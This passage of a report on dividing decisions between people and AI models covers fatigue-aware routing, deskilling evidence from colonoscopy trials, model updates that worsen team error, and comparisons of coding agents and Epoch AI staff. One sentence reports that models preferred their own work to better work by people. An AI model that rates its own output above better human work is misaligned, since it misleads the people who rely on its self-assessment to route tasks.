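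To deal with this, the paper makes the router depend on time. The best router sends a case to the person only if the person's current chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. If a doctor is right on 90% of some kind of case in the morning and 80% in the late afternoon, and the model is right on 85% all day, the doctor should take those cases only in the morning. The router has no direct measure of the doctor's current state, so it estimates it from whether the doctor's recent answers were right. Those results are available only for cases that the router sent to the doctor and someone later checked. Between checks, the router uses the last known result.

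Two versions of this router beat ordinary deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were simulated, although some of their changes in accuracy followed those of real annotators. In this approach, the router's choices don't affect how the person's accuracy changes over time. In a real clinic, the router might cause some of the tiredness, since a doctor who gets only difficult cases has no easy ones in between. The paper mentions other recent work that treats accuracy as a function of how much work the person has already done, which would let a router account for the tiredness it causes.

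People's effort may change too. The German screening data gave weak evidence that radiologists look less carefully at scans that software has tagged as normal. An earlier study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, found that doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when software was marking suspicious growths.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI also comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after software to detect growths came into routine use. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

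Nobody assigned the doctors or the periods at random, so the season, a change in the patients or a trend already under way could explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

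| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between individual doctors, neither group's results differed clearly between the first and last phases. But a considerable loss remains possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a detection rate as low as about 23%, a fall of five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors who are still learning would be expected to improve over two years anyway.

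Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in the Polish study were still using the software in other examinations when their unaided results fell, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. The loss may therefore disappear once people work alone again. Even a temporary loss matters to a team that divides its cases, because its members must do well unaided while the model is in use.

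Other evidence is mostly reassuring. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without the software did not decline after a hospital introduced it, and that doctors who were already good at finding growths improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the software did better colonoscopies later, but the study included only six doctors. In long studies, it is also hard to separate the effect of the software from the effect of practice.

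In all these studies, the software gave advice during examinations that doctors carried out themselves. Dividing the work instead takes some kinds of case away from people entirely, so they get no practice on them. They may keep or even improve their skill on the cases they still see, but lose it on the ones they would have to take over if the model failed. The colonoscopy studies provide no direct evidence on this. An organisation that wants people to be able to take over could regularly give them some of the model's cases, though this would take up their time.

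### When the model changes

Replacing a model with a more accurate one can increase the team's error. In the three-region example, switching to the model with the higher standalone accuracy raised the error from 2% to 27% until someone changed the router. Sometimes the error stays higher even with a new router. Suppose an update makes the photograph program much better on blurred photographs and slightly worse on sharp ones. The doctor would still make 40 mistakes on the sharp photographs and 20 on the blurred ones.

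| Mistakes on 1,000 photographs | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Program on the 800 sharp ones | 8 | 24 |
| Program on the 200 blurred ones | 40 | 8 |
| Program alone | 48 | 32 |
| Program on sharp, doctor on blurred | 28 | 44 |
| Best possible division | 28 | 32 |

The update cuts the program's own mistakes by a third. But under the existing division, the team's mistakes rise from 28 to 44, because the old program, though worse overall, was better at the decisions the team gave it. The best division now gives every decision to the program, which makes 32 mistakes, still more than the team made before the update.

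People's habits are harder to update than a router. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed that improving a model's predictions can make the team perform worse. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, this happens because people come to rely on the model too much. A doctor who has learned over months that the old program is safe on sharp photographs will keep trusting the new one on them, although it makes three times as many mistakes there.

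An organisation can check for this before it switches by running both versions on the same labelled cases and looking at those that only the old version gets right. In the example, these would include at least 16 sharp photographs, which the program's overall accuracy would not reveal.

Current language models show the same unevenness. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software engineering Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. The differences are small, but a company that switched its programming work from Fable to Astra because of the overall score would have moved it to the weaker model for that work.

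### Whether people still have an advantage

As models improve, the areas where people do better than models may shrink or disappear. Evidence that a model is unreliable at a task does not show that a person should do it, because the person might be worse.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, so a division of work based on the March figures would have been out of date by October.

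The best division depends on how often researchers succeed at these tasks, as well as how often agents do. If researchers succeeded at 95% of the monitoring and 20% of the model-serving code, they should keep the monitoring and hand over the code, even though the agents are good at the monitoring and bad at the code. Researchers probably succeed at much more than 20% of that code, since writing it is part of their job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". But we cannot tell from the agents' success rates alone how large the researchers' advantage is, or on which tasks they have one.

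Epoch AI's tests come closer to comparing models with people, because its staff grade models on tasks from their own work by the standards they expect of each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

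This is better evidence that people still have an advantage, at least in one organisation's work. It is not conclusive, because the standard employers expect is not a measured success rate, and employees may sometimes fall short of it too. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so a router that relied on a model's judgement of its own output would leave the model with some tasks that should go to people.

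Other studies suggest the opposite. In the trial of written diagnosis that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone did much better than doctors who could use it. Theory suggests that such results will become more common unless people get better at using AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models people who double-count the evidence they share with the AI. As the AI's evidence grows, the squared error of a person with advice approaches 1 + 2s times that of the AI alone, where s is the overlap. At 45% overlap, the person has nearly twice the AI's squared error. The paper concludes that the AI alone eventually does better at any overlap, unless people learn to use its advice better.

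The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. A written case gives the doctor and the model the same facts, so the doctor has no side information. Epoch's tasks require models to gather context that Epoch's employees may already have. If a person's advantage comes from a model's limited capacity or training data, it is likely to shrink with each new model. An advantage from side information can last until the model gets the same information.

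A model can improve enough that asking a person is no longer worth the effort, even though the person is still more accurate. Suppose the photograph program's error rate on blurred photographs falls from 20% to 12%, and the effort of each reading by a doctor counts as 3% of a mistake. The doctor still errs on only 10% of those photographs, but adding 3% for the effort brings the total to 13%, which is worse than the program's 12%. To notice when this happens, an organisation has to keep giving some of the same cases to people and the model independently, and repeat the comparison after each update.
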